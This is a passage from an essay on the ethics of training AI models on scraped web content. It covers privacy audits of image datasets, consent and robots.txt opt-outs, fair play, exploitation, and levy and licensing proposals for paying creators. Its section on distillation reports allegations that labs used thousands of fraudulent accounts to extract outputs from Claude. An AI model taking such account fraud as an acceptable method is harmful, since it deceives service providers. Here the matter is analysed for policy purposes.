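In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (June 2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They audited CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images with more than two million downloads. They used software to flag possible personal information in a random 0.1% of it (12.8 million items), then checked the flagged items by hand. They found credit cards, passports and driving licences. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. Such pictures often came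 from news articles or blogs, where the parents may well have agreed to publication.

The team used a stricter procedure to estimate the number of résumés. A keyword search produced 3,634 images they could download, of which 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. The researchers then looked for a public profile or news story that shared the person's name and at least three other details. They found a match for 168 of the 805, and from this estimated that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. Even the lower figure probably misses many, but it is only about one item in 94,000, so the finding shows a serious risk to particular people, not that most of the collection is private. Faces were more common. CommonPool's creators had used software to blur them, but the researchers estimated that it had missed at least 100 million.

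Hong and colleagues conclude that indiscriminate scraping cannot respect the setting in which people shared something, because the software cannot detect that setting. US law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog write in *The Great Scrape* that public availability "shouldn’t give scrapers a free pass" and that scraping violates nearly all the key principles of privacy law.

These arguments give only partial support to asking first. Nissenbaum contrasts her theory with "notice and choice", which treats any practice as acceptable once people have had a chance to refuse. In her view, consent doesn't always make a bad use of information acceptable, and some good uses may not need it. Her theory also concerns personal information, so it gives a strong reason to keep résumés and hospital photographs out of image generators, but a much weaker one to exclude a recipe that the baker hoped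 strangers would learn from.

### Did posting give permission?

Creators can give up a right they hold, and one influential defence of training is that they did so when they posted their work. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, made this argument at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2024. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman describes content on the open web* (2024), he said the "social contract" since the 1990s had been that content on the open web was fair use and that anyone could copy and reproduce it. "That has been freeware, if you like," he added. He made an exception for publishers who had told crawlers to do nothing except index their pages for search, and called those cases a grey area for the courts.

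Suleyman's terms are inconsistent. Fair use requires no permission, so it needs no contract. Freeware is software that its owner has chosen to give away, usually while keeping other rights in it. Calling a web page freeware assumes that its owner has made that choice, which is in dispute.

Some creators have consented expressly, by using an open licence. Most people who post online have not, so Suleyman's claim has to rest on tacit consent, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as consent given by actions or omissions without an explicit undertaking. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a board meeting where the chair announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at 8 am instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. If the members say nothing, Simmons holds that they have consented, according to T. R. Edward's discussion of the case.

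In his 1976 article, quoted in IAPSS's *Tacit consent individual will and political obligation*, Simmons also set conditions for silence to count as consent. It must be clear that consent is called for, and the person must know this. There must be a reasonable period for objections, with a known way to make them and a known deadline. Objecting must be reasonably easy and must not have extremely damaging consequences.

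The board meeting meets all of these conditions, but a recipe posted in 2012 meets hardly any. The baker could not have known that silence would count as consent to training generative AI, because the technology did not exist. Nobody announced a period or deadline for objections. CommonPool draws on copies of the web from as far back as 2014, and Hong and colleagues found that most of the résumés they could date were online before 2022. The last condition is less of a problem for Suleyman, because telling AI crawlers to stay away does a website little harm. But someone who posts on a platform may be able to refuse only by leaving it, and an illustrator who left could lose most of her clients.

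The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that consent also requires people to act in the belief that they are changing what someone else is entitled or obliged to do, as *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* explains. He gave the example of a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. Visitors usually go in to enjoy themselves, not to take on an obligation. People who post recipes are likewise thinking about their readers, not about giving permission for AI training. Nozick joked that tacit consent "isn’t worth the paper it’s not written on", and his own theory gives consent a central place.

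Suleyman's argument is stronger if he means a custom rather than a contract. People who put up websites in the 1990s knew that strangers would read and quote them, and that search engines would copy their pages to index them. Site owners have been able to turn crawlers away since 1994, but most did not, because search engines sent them visitors. Allowing crawlers was a reasonable sign that they accepted indexing. It is much weaker evidence that they accepted AI training, a use they had never heard of and that may send them no visitors.

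The argument is stronger for recent posts. Someone comes fairly close to meeting Simmons's conditions if she puts an essay on her own website in 2026, knows that developers train on such pages and blocks no crawlers. Whether training on new posts is acceptable therefore depends partly on how well refusals work.

### How refusals work, and how they fail

The main way to refuse is the robots.txt file, a text file at the top level of a website. The owner writes the name of a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. A single slash means the whole site, and an asterisk in place of a name means every crawler not named in the file. A crawler that follows the rules reads this file first. Owners can also attach a similar instruction, called an X-Robots-Tag, to an individual image. Creators who don't run the site have to rely on less direct signals, such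 as watermarks and copyright notices.

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, November 2025) examined all of these signals in English-language samples of CommonPool. About 2.6% of the images carried a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the file's metadata, which suggests about 122 million in the whole collection. The team also checked 955 images by hand and found watermarks on 106 of them, or 11%. A developer who wanted to respect watermarks would struggle to do so automatically, because about half the images flagged by the most accurate detection program had no watermark, and the program missed about 40% of the watermarked images.

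Lee and colleagues also read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. These domains supplied about 45% of the sample, and 60% of their images came from sites that prohibit scraping. Images known to come from sites with a ban therefore make up about 27% of the sample, but the researchers did not check the terms of the remaining sites.

It is also unclear whose wishes these signals express. Most of the bans covered scraping in general and did not mention AI. Website operators wrote them, and may have been more worried about competitors than about artists. Many images came from companies that store or deliver files for other sites, so their terms don't show what the photographer wanted. A copyright notice shows that someone claims to own an image, but the owner might be happy for developers to use it.

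The robots.txt files were more specific. Files that named GPTBot covered 578,498 images, and 93% of them were on sites that shut it out completely. Practically every site that named Anthropic's crawler shut it out. But only 4% of the images under a rule for unnamed crawlers were on sites that shut out all such crawlers. CommonPool is a list of links, so everyone who uses it has to download the images again. The download program does not identify itself as GPTBot, and the June audit found that it obeyed instructions attached to single images but ignored robots.txt. A site owner could therefore block every well-known AI company, and anyone training a model on CommonPool could still download the site's images.

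Opting out can also come too late. Lee and colleagues found that CommonPool includes many sites that now block Common Crawl, the archive it came from. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so they suspect that the owners added the block after it had copied their pages. Such blocks have multiplied since 2023, but they do not remove copies that developers already have or copies on other sites. The June audit found an image of a military document showing a US social security number. Someone using the name on the document had posted the image on social media, but CommonPool had taken it from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have helped.

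Refusals have limited legal force in the United States. Financier Worldwide's *Data scraping, AI and the battle for the open web* reports that courts there have declined to apply the main anti-hacking law to the scraping of public data, even when the scraper ignored robots.txt. In Germany, robots.txt is legally enforceable, with exceptions for scientific research.

### Opt-in, opt-out and imagined consent

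Developers could treat silence as a no (opt-in) or as a yes (opt-out). The choice matters because most people never answer. Suppose 50,000 out of a million bloggers would refuse, 50,000 would agree, and the other 900,000 would do nothing. An opt-out system would give the developer 950,000 blogs and an opt-in system 50,000, even though the bloggers' opinions are the same in both cases.

Opt-out is fair only to people who know they need to object. Hong and colleagues describe someone who discovered private medical records in LAION-5B, a collection similar to CommonPool. When this person asked for the records to be removed, one of the collection's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Most people in such a collection never learn they are in it, which is why Lee and colleagues recommend opt-in. Opt-in would leave out many people who don't mind but never reply,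 and whether developers could build good models from what remained is a separate factual question.

A third option is hypothetical consent, in which a developer argues that creators would have agreed if someone had asked them. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient, because the patient cannot answer and waiting would be dangerous. A blogger with an email address can answer, and waiting for the reply endangers no one. Consent normally justifies an act because someone actually gave it, so a developer who expects creators to agree still needs to ask them.

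In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 AI researchers and industry professionals and 212 members of the public in 2025. Among the practitioners, 64% opposed training without explicit consent and 31% supported it. Among the public, 90% opposed it and 4% supported it. The paper describes this as a question about copyrighted material, but the survey asked whether companies should be able to train on "publicly available data", such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent".

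This was a convenience sample, recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. Most respondents lived in Europe, and 30% of the public group worked in technology. Respondents were also unusually pessimistic about AI. Only 10% of the public group expected its long-term effect on society to be good, compared with 17% in a much larger US survey by the Pew Research Center. The true level of opposition may well be below 90%, but it would have to be far lower for Suleyman's claim that free use had been the general understanding to hold.

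The result is weaker evidence against hypothetical consent, because people who want to be asked might still agree. Someone who would gladly give a developer her photographs could have answered that companies need her permission. The survey also did not mention payment, an easy opt-out or any public benefit, all of which might have changed people's answers.

### Who would hold the veto

Defenders of free training reply that copyright never let anyone forbid learning. But developers also make copies of the work, and both Locke and Hegel offer some support for giving its creators a say over those copies. The reply also does not answer the objection about résumés and medical records, because that objection never depended on copyright.

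Another reply is that refusals would block valuable uses. ITIF calls public web data a "foundational input" for AI and notes that AI systems also consult it to check facts. It reports that US organisations produced 40 notable foundation models in 2025, Chinese organisations 15 and EU organisations only 3, and suggests that access to data may be one reason. Europe also has less investment and fewer large technology companies, so these numbers are very weak evidence of how asking for consent would affect AI development. A greater worry is that the people with the most to hide would refuse first. For instance, a manufacturer might withhold its safety notices from a model that customers use to compare products.

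People who believe in side constraints expect that respecting rights will sometimes lead to worse outcomes. In 1978, a Pennsylvania court declined to order a man to donate bone marrow to his dying cousin, whose life it might have saved. The judge thought the refusal morally indefensible but would not force him. A defender of consent might say that if the law protects a refusal that could lead to a death, it can surely protect a blogger's refusal to let posts be used for training. But the court was protecting a man's body, which matters far more to him than a blog post does to its author, so it is easier to argue that a large public benefit should outweigh the blogger's refusal.

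Cory Doctorow expects that if the law gave creators a right to refuse training, publishers, studios and record labels would make them sign it over as a condition of being published. The companies could then sell the permission and keep most of the money. Financier Worldwide notes that platforms can also use robots.txt to block access to posts they don't own, even when the people who wrote them want to share them. In a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that scraped public profiles, a US appeals court warned that letting platforms decide who may collect such data risked creating "information monopolies", according to IAPP's *Training AI on personal data scraped from the web*.

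Doctorow's argument is convincing for musicians and novelists who depend on a few large companies, but it does not apply to a baker with her own website, who can decide for herself and edit her own robots.txt file. It is also more an argument against letting creators sell the right to consent to training than against giving it to them. Lawmakers could make that right non-transferable, as French law does with moral rights, so that a publisher could not consent on an author's behalf. Developers would then have to reach the creators themselves, which is manageable for a novel with one author but very difficult for a film with hundreds of contributors or a forum thread written under pseudonyms.

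## The objection that creators get nothing back

Some creators are happy for models to learn from their posts and agree that chatbots are useful, but object that a company sells the result and gives them nothing in return. An illustrator who takes this view would leave her drawings in the dataset and ask for a share of the gains. How strong her claim is, and what would satisfy it, depends on why it might be wrong for the company to keep all the gains.

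### Fair play

The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described one possible reason in 1955. He wrote that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict them all, those who have obeyed the rules "have a right to a similar submission" from those who benefited (quoted in *Political Obligation*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The American philosopher John Rawls later called this the duty of fair play. If neighbours agree during a drought to water their gardens only on alternate days, someone who waters every day cheats the others, even if his extra water makes no difference to the supply.

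Wikipedia fits this description well. Its volunteers follow rules about sources and neutrality, remove vandalism, and publish their text under an open licence. A developer who trains on the whole encyclopedia and sells the model benefits from their restraint without exercising any. A baker who blogs fits the description poorly, because she follows no common rules and gives up nothing for other bloggers. It is a stretch to call the entire web a cooperative scheme, as Macpherson and Tumadóttir's idea of a bargain between websites and platforms would imply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, Simmons thinks even modern states are too large and impersonal to count as cooperative schemes.

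Nozick rejected the whole principle. He imagined a neighbourhood of 365 people who set up a public address system and assign each resident a day to broadcast music, news and stories. One resident has enjoyed the programmes from his window for 138 days when his turn comes. Nozick thought the resident owed nothing, because he had never agreed to take part and people cannot put others in their debt just by giving them things. By the same reasoning, OpenAI does not owe a baker anything just because she posted a recipe.

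Nozick's example does little to help developers, because they have clearly accepted the benefit rather than merely received it. Simmons draws this distinction, and allows that people may owe their share if they know that a cooperative scheme provides the benefit and consider it worth what they must contribute. Developers send out crawlers to fetch Wikipedia, pay to store and filter the text, and know that volunteers wrote it.

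Fair play still gives most creators very little. It requires a developer to share the burdens, not the profits, and the developer would owe this to the people who keep the scheme going. Credit, money for servers or help with maintenance might be enough, and some philosophers think those who benefit may choose what to give in return. The illustrator is not part of such a scheme, so she needs a different argument.

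### A deal that helps both sides

Exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that this can happen even when both sides gain. Locke discussed a merchant who sells an anchor to the captain of a ship in distress for £5,000 when anchors normally cost £100. The captain would rather pay than lose the ship, but Locke considered the price unjust. An earlier edition of the entry gives the example of American college athletes, whose universities earned a great deal from their games while the athletes gained little.

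*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) accuses developers who train on copyrighted work of exploitation, and criticizes the lack of licensing deals and fair payment. If creators can gain from a deal and still be exploited, pointing out that they have free chatbots does not answer this charge. But a critic who calls the division of the gains unfair needs some idea of what a fair division would be.

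Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* credits the American philosopher Alan Wertheimer with popularising the idea that a price is exploitative when a defective market has distorted it. By this standard, the anchor should cost £100, because that is what it would fetch if several merchants were competing to sell it.

The market for training data is flawed. Most creators never receive an offer, and *Market Design for AI* (2026) argues that when developers do buy work, their market power lets them pay less for it. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* notes that platforms license their users' posts to AI firms, so a platform may be paid for a volunteer's forum answers while the volunteer receives nothing.

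Repairing the market might not help the average creator much. In a competitive market, the price of an essay would tend towards its marginal value, which is close to zero. Wertheimer's standard would give far more to creators whose work is hard to replace, such as the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski, whose name people added to prompts in the image generator Stable Diffusion to get high-quality fantasy scenes. An ordinary blogger who wants more would have to appeal to the value of all the essays together, which is a reasonable standard of fairness but not a competitive price.

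Defenders can also use what philosophers call the nonworseness claim. A developer was free to ignore the baker's recipe, which would have given her nothing, so defenders argue that using it cannot be worse than ignoring it if she ends up no worse off. This reasoning works best for a worker who has accepted a badly paid job that the employer had no duty to offer. The baker accepted no such offer, and creators who have lost income say they are worse off.

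### "Enough, and as good"

Locke's condition of leaving "enough, and as good" for others seems to apply to developers too. They easily meet its literal terms, because training on a work does not use it up. In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze (2024) quotes an artist who compares training to robots harvesting a farmer's wheat without consent. But the artist, unlike the farmer, still has the work afterwards. Goetze considers image generation a theft of creative labour, but concedes for this reason that Locke's condition does not apply directly.

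Goetze keeps the underlying idea that justice limits how much anyone may take, and combines it with Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit those who have least. In Goetze's view, image generators fail this test because they threaten the income of artists who were already badly off, while the gains go to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. *Big Data Justice* (Spiekermann, Slavny and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument about public data in general. It accepts that data is plentiful and isn't used up, but argues that this doesn't mean it must be free, since free use promotes inequality.

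Nozick's version of Locke's condition suits developers better. He asked whether taking something leaves others worse off because they can no longer use it. He expressly excluded the harm a seller suffers from a competitor who takes materials and makes the same product. He also thought a medical researcher who made a new drug from easily available materials could refuse to sell it except on his own terms. A developer might claim to be in the researcher's position, but Nozick was discussing materials nobody owned, and the illustrator says she owned her drawings.

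Goetze's argument has a different problem. It would condemn far more than unpaid training. An image generator trained entirely on licensed pictures could take just as much work from poor artists. Goetze accepts that royalties would not remedy the injustice, because the machines would still be so much faster than people. The complaint is then really about automation, and paying every contributor would not resolve it.

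### Enclosure

Between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, English landowners fenced off common land and made it private property. Boyle (2002), in *Fencing off ideas*, describes how critics blamed this enclosure for turning independent farmers into seasonal labourers, beggars and thieves. Many economic historians reply that owners who could keep the proceeds invested in drainage and sheep, that the land produced more grain, and that fewer people starved. This defence resembles the collective-benefit argument and has the same weakness, because a rise in total output does not show that the people who had used the common shared in it.

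Boyle saw the growth of rights over ideas, genes and collections of facts as a second enclosure. He cites *Moore v. Regents*, in which the California Supreme Court held that Moore, a patient, had no property right in a valuable cell line derived from his spleen. The court feared that such rights would make it harder for scientists to share cells, but it spoke approvingly of the patent on the cell line. Creators see the same double standard in AI developers, who treat creators' claims as an obstacle to innovation but defend their own as a reward for it. The court did let Moore sue his doctor for not telling him about the research, so he had a claim about consent even though he had no share in the product.

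Unlike enclosure, training leaves the original common open. Anyone can still read the baker's recipe, and the company closes off only the model it made with the recipe's help. Boyle's argument is also awkward for creators who want a new right over training, because he was attacking the spread of such rights. Craig (2025) warns in *The AI-Copyright Trap* that relying on copyright to protect creators from AI may serve a few powerful interests and do more harm than good.

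Developers who publish their models' parameters have a fairly good answer to the charge of enclosure. Anyone with suitable hardware can run, study or adapt an open-weight model, and competition between hosts keeps the price down for everyone else. This gives the public something that OpenAI does not give it with its leading models. But an open model does not help an illustrator who has lost commissions, and it may make things worse for her, since nobody can withdraw it once people have downloaded it.

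### Scraping and distillation

Creators also accuse developers of inconsistency, because developers call other people's public work free to learn from but object when competitors learn from their models. Competitors do this by distillation, which means sending a strong model a very large number of questions and training their own model on the replies so that it answers similarly. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models.

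In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new chatbot model, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether it had gained "unauthorized" access to OpenAI's data. *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee* (Sherman, 2025), an essay for the privacy group EPIC, called the reaction hypocritical because OpenAI had built its models partly by scraping enormous amounts of data without permission. Sherman did not dismiss concerns about the theft of American intellectual property, but warned that the evidence against DeepSeek was still uncertain.

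The accusations have since become much more detailed. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Heal Security's *Anthropic Claude Under Large Scale Distillation Attacks By Chinese AI Labs*. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused those companies and three others, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of running large-scale distillation campaigns. The government technology news site MeriTalk reports that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was common practice worldwide and accused the United States of a double standard, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

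Most arguments for free training also apply to distillation. A competitor's model learns patterns from Claude's answers, and Claude works as well as before. No single answer matters much, and the public gets another chatbot, which in DeepSeek's case anyone can download. The competitor could even argue, as some developers do, that its training was necessary, if it had no other way to build such a good model so cheaply.

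eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that competitors could use distillation to gain valuable abilities "without bearing the full cost of developing them independently". A novelist could make the same complaint about OpenAI. Her claim is stronger in one respect, because US copyright protects her book but not text generated without human authorship.

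### How far the two cases match

One difference is that customers of OpenAI and Anthropic accept terms that forbid this use, while visitors to the baker's blog promise nothing. A developer can consistently say that people are free to learn unless they have promised otherwise. But many websites also have terms against scraping. Sherman says that some of OpenAI's methods broke other companies' terms, and mentions the allegation that the company transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. Developers can answer that nobody clicked "I agree" when a crawler visited. That may matter in court, but the baker can't realistically make every reader accept a contract before seeing a recipe.

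The philosopher James McIntyre offers a principle that would treat both cases alike. He compares websites to art galleries, which may ban photography, and concludes that a site's owner may ban crawlers that collect training data. A developer that obeys robots.txt and forbids distillation would be following this principle, because the owner decides in both cases. This is probably the best answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it means giving up the claim that developers need nobody's permission, at least where an owner has refused. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, adds that the principle leaves many artists dependent on platforms they do not control. Meta, for example, trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse.

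The methods of access also differ. Using thousands of fake accounts is deceptive whatever the purpose, unlike using an ordinary crawler that identifies itself. But this difference does not justify OpenAI's use of pirated books for two early models. It also does not explain why the developers' own terms would forbid distillation even by a competitor that opened an account in its own name and paid for every token.

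Substitution is a better reason for treating the cases differently. A distilled model competes for the same customers as the original and may get much of its ability from that one source. Losing access to Claude's answers could make the competitor's model noticeably worse, whereas losing one recipe would have no noticeable effect on OpenAI's models. But some creators face substitution too. Goetze reports that Rutkowski and other artists say demand for their commissioned work fell as image generators learned to imitate them. Developers also depend on creators collectively, and would have no models to sell if they lost all creators' work at once.

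Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, has called large-scale distillation "a serious national security threat", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Such a threat could justify stopping Chinese companies even if scraping and distillation were otherwise identical, but it would not justify stopping a start-up in Ohio, which the terms also cover.

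Scraping and distillation therefore differ most when the creator is a blogger whose page was crawled openly, and least when she is an illustrator whose pictures a developer took against the site's terms. Even where the two cases match, the inconsistency of defending scraping while objecting to distillation doesn't show which position developers should give up. China's commerce ministry uses it to defend distillation, and Sherman uses it to criticise scraping. But developers who object to distillation as free riding, even when it involves no deception, accept that free use of costly work can wrong its maker without harming the original. They therefore can't dismiss creators' complaints just by saying that training is non-rival.

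### Whether a free chatbot counts as a return

Another reply is that many posts were gifts. Someone who explained on a forum how to restart a printer wanted to help strangers and never expected payment, so it seems odd to demand it on their behalf. This is convincing for much of the web, but some gifts came with conditions. In *A New Contract for Artists in the Age of Generative AI*, Salvaggio (2023) notes that the early web's gift economy relied partly on share-alike licences such as Wikipedia's, and objects that image generators discard the credit and free sharing those licences require. A musician who plays for free in a park may welcome every listener and still feel that someone who sells a recording owes her something.

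Developers can also say that creators are repaid as users. Suppose free access to a chatbot is worth $100 a year to the average person. At the generous rate of $1.80 per essay, a writer would need about 56 essays in the training data for her share to exceed that. Most people have probably posted less, so by this calculation free access is worth more to them than their share would be. The people with a claim to more are professionals and very active volunteers.

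But the baker's sister, who has never posted anything, gets the same chatbot, and the baker would have it too if she had deleted her blog before the crawler arrived. The baker benefits from AI, but her contribution gets her nothing she would not have had anyway. If one person in a shared flat cooks dinner for everyone every night, the fact that the cook also eats does not mean the others have done their share.

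Getting the same benefit as everyone else can sometimes be a fair return for contributing. In Britain, blood donors have no better claim to a transfusion than anyone else, and few feel cheated. But they agreed to give, and they gave to a public health service that doesn't charge patients for the blood. A non-profit organisation that trained an open model on volunteered work would be in a similar position to the health service, unlike a company that collected work without asking and sells access to the model.

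*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out that people whose personal information ends up in training data bear the privacy risks, while others may receive the benefits, such as better healthcare. A developer can also end free access whenever it likes. And if Nozick is right that people cannot create a debt by conferring benefits nobody asked for, they presumably cannot cancel one that way either. For example, someone who owes a painter $500 cannot settle the bill by mowing her lawn unasked.

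Access to a free chatbot is probably more than enough compensation for someone who once posted an explanation of how to restart a printer. An illustrator who has lost half her commissions to an image generator has a much better claim to further compensation, particularly if people use her name to generate pictures in her style.

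## The view that developers may use the work but must pay

Some people accept that developers can't realistically ask millions of creators for permission, but think developers should still pay for the work. On this view, a benefit to everyone may excuse developers from asking but not from paying. Ethics and law both have well-known examples of this, and proposals published since December 2025 would apply the idea to AI in four ways.

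### A justified act can leave a debt

In 1978, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a mountain blizzard. The hiker finds a locked, empty cabin, breaks a window to get in, and survives for three days by eating the owner's food and burning the owner's furniture. Feinberg thought the hiker was clearly justified but still owed the owner compensation, because the food and furniture belonged to the owner.

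The Minnesota Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910). A steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they broke, while the waves threw it against the dock. The court considered this sensible but upheld a $500 award to the dock's owners because the crew had "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". Vermont's highest court had held two years earlier that a dock owner could not turn a boat away in such a storm. Under these two rulings, a dock owner cannot refuse a boat in a storm but is entitled to payment, which is roughly what supporters of compulsory payment want for creators.

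A company building a chatbot is under much less pressure than the hiker. That strengthens the case for payment, because if saving a life does not cancel the debt, helping people draft emails presumably doesn't either. The company also has a weaker excuse for not asking permission, since the hiker had nobody to ask.

The cabin comparison gives less support to creators who have lost nothing. A hiker who broke a window to get in, but then only sat on the floor, would owe the owner a new window and perhaps thanks. A developer who trains on a bread recipe without drawing readers away from the baker has caused no such damage to pay for.

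The two dissenting judges in *Vincent* thought that people who build a dock and do business with ships accept the risk of storm damage. A defender of free training could say that people who post in public likewise accept the risk that their work will be used. But someone who started a blog in 2012 did not know about generative AI the way dock owners know about storms.

Compulsory purchase of land follows the same pattern on a larger scale. A government that needs a field for a road can take it without the farmer's agreement, but the US Constitution requires "just compensation". In 1960, the US Supreme Court said this rule was meant to stop the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens". By that reasoning, the collective-benefit argument becomes a reason to pay illustrators, because the more widely people share the benefits of AI, the harder it is to explain why illustrators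 should bear the burden. But this does not show that developers in particular should pay, since the money could come from taxes if the whole public gains.

Owners can also have a right to compensation when they keep what they own. New York once required landlords to let cable television companies run wires across their buildings, and a state commission set the usual payment at one dollar. In 1982, the Supreme Court held that a landlord was entitled to compensation even for a thin cable on her roof, but it did not set the amount. A creator's right to payment could likewise be real but worth about as little, because one essay's share of a model is so small.

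### Setting a price without the owner

In 1972, two American lawyers, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, introduced the distinction between property rules, which let an owner refuse, and liability rules, which entitle the owner only to payment. Under a liability rule, a court or another public body sets the price, as Congress did for piano rolls in 1909.

Calabresi and Melamed gave the example of a tract split among 1,000 owners, which a neighbouring town wants for a park. The park may be worth more to the town than the land is to its owners, but each owner can delay the sale by holding out for a larger share. A liability rule solves that problem by removing the owners' power to refuse, but the official price may be too low, especially for an owner who is attached to the land and would not have sold at the market price.

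They also described a third kind of protection, inalienability, which prevents owners from giving something up even if they want to. Lawmakers could combine it with a liability rule, so that creators cannot refuse a use but also cannot sign away their right to payment.

### Winners who could pay, and winners who do

Economists have two common tests for a change that helps some people and hurts others. A change passes the Pareto test if at least one person gains and nobody loses. It passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

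Suppose a new model is worth $20 to each of a million users, earns its developer $10 million, and costs 1,000 creators $4,000 each. Then

net gain = $20 million + $10 million − $4 million = $26 million.

The model easily passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, but it fails the Pareto test unless someone actually pays the creators their $4 million. The table shows what happens if the developer pays that amount to the people who lost income, and if it instead divides the money equally among all 100,000 people whose work it used.

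| Gain or loss | Nobody pays | Developer makes good the losses | Developer pays all contributors equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million users | +$20 million | +$20 million | +$20 million |
| Developer | +$10 million | +$6 million | +$6 million |
| 1,000 creators who lost income | −$4 million | $0 | −$3.96 million |
| 99,000 other contributors | $0 | $0 | +$3.96 million |
| Total | +$26 million | +$26 million | +$26 million |

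The total is $26 million in every case, so a developer cannot use that total to justify paying nothing. Kaldor wrote in 1939 that whether the losers should be compensated was a political question, on which economists as such had little to say.

Compensating people for a loss is also very different from giving them a share of a gain. If the developer pays every contributor equally, each gets $40, and the creators who lost income are each still $3,960 short. If it pays only for losses, the volunteers whose forum answers improved the model get nothing. Anyone who thinks the volunteers deserve part of the profit needs a way to decide how much, whereas the losses can be measured, at least in principle.

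The table leaves out the cost of administering payments and any effect they have on what developers do. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta financed, argues that easier access to data always means smaller direct benefits for its owners, and vice versa. Biga's main question is whether strengthening creators' position is worth giving up a significant part of the extra economic benefit of unrestricted AI development. In the example, paying creators does not reduce that benefit, because the $4 million only moves from the developer to the creators. Biga's question becomes relevant if having to pay leads the developer to release a worse model, or none.

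Supporters of payment also have to explain why these losses deserve compensation. Electric lighting ruined many candlemakers, and the lighting companies owed them nothing. One answer is that developers build their models from creators' work, while the lighting companies did not use candlemakers' work to make bulbs. That reasoning supports paying creators for contributing to a model more than compensating them for income they lose to it. An illustrator could lose the same commissions to an image generator trained entirely on other people's drawings, and this answer would give her no claim against its developer.

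### A levy on revenue in Europe

*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from the European digital-policy group Open Future, proposes payment for contributing to a training set. It assumes that individual licences will never cover most of the material in one. The largest developers make deals with the largest rightsholders, which leaves out individual creators and small AI companies.

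A company would have to pay if it sold access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever it was based and wherever it had trained the model. It would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single fund. At a rate of, say, 2%, a company with €500 million of such revenue would owe €10 million. Researchers would owe nothing, and neither would developers who release a model under an open-source licence, until someone sold access to it.

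Most of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, which gather royalties for many people and share them out. Authors and performers would be guaranteed a share. A fixed part would go to institutions that look after public material, including libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Wikipedia, which has a good claim under the principle of fair play, could therefore receive money even though its volunteers never expected royalties.

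The proposal combines a liability rule with a form of inalienability, since creators could not waive their claim. This restriction partly addresses Doctorow's worry that publishers would make authors sign over any new right.

In exchange, creators would lose the right to opt out that EU law now gives them. A baker who wanted to keep her recipes out of training would have to put them behind a paywall or another access control, because telling crawlers to stay away would no longer have legal effect. Open Future calls this control through access. The change would be a considerable loss for someone who wants people to read her work for free but does not want companies to train on it.

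The proposal would benefit European developers too. Open Future says the proposal is its own, though it consulted Mistral, a French AI company that had already called for a levy, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Both companies would gain legal access to everything on the open web for a predictable fee. Open Future has not settled how large each share of the fund should be or exactly where the exemption for open models should end.

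Under a levy, nobody has to prove individual losses, but the payments don't reflect those losses either. An illustrator who has lost half her commissions might receive the same as a colleague whose income has doubled. A baker who writes a blog may receive nothing if no collecting society knows about it.

### One licence for India

A committee appointed by the Indian government had proposed a similar scheme eleven months earlier. According to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, the scheme would let developers train on all copyrighted works they had accessed lawfully, "as a matter of right", in return for royalties fixed under the law. IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) explains that the committee rejected both free use and ordinary voluntary licensing.

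Informist's *Govt recommends blanket licence for AI cos to use copyright protected works* (2025) reports that developers would start paying once they put a model on the market. A government-appointed committee would set the rates, which companies and rightsholders could challenge in court, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). A new non-profit body would receive the money and pass it to a separate organisation for each type of work, such as music or books. Those organisations would pay people who had registered their works, including non-members. Sharma's *Nasscom pushes back against DPIIT plan* (2025) notes that rightsholders could not opt out.

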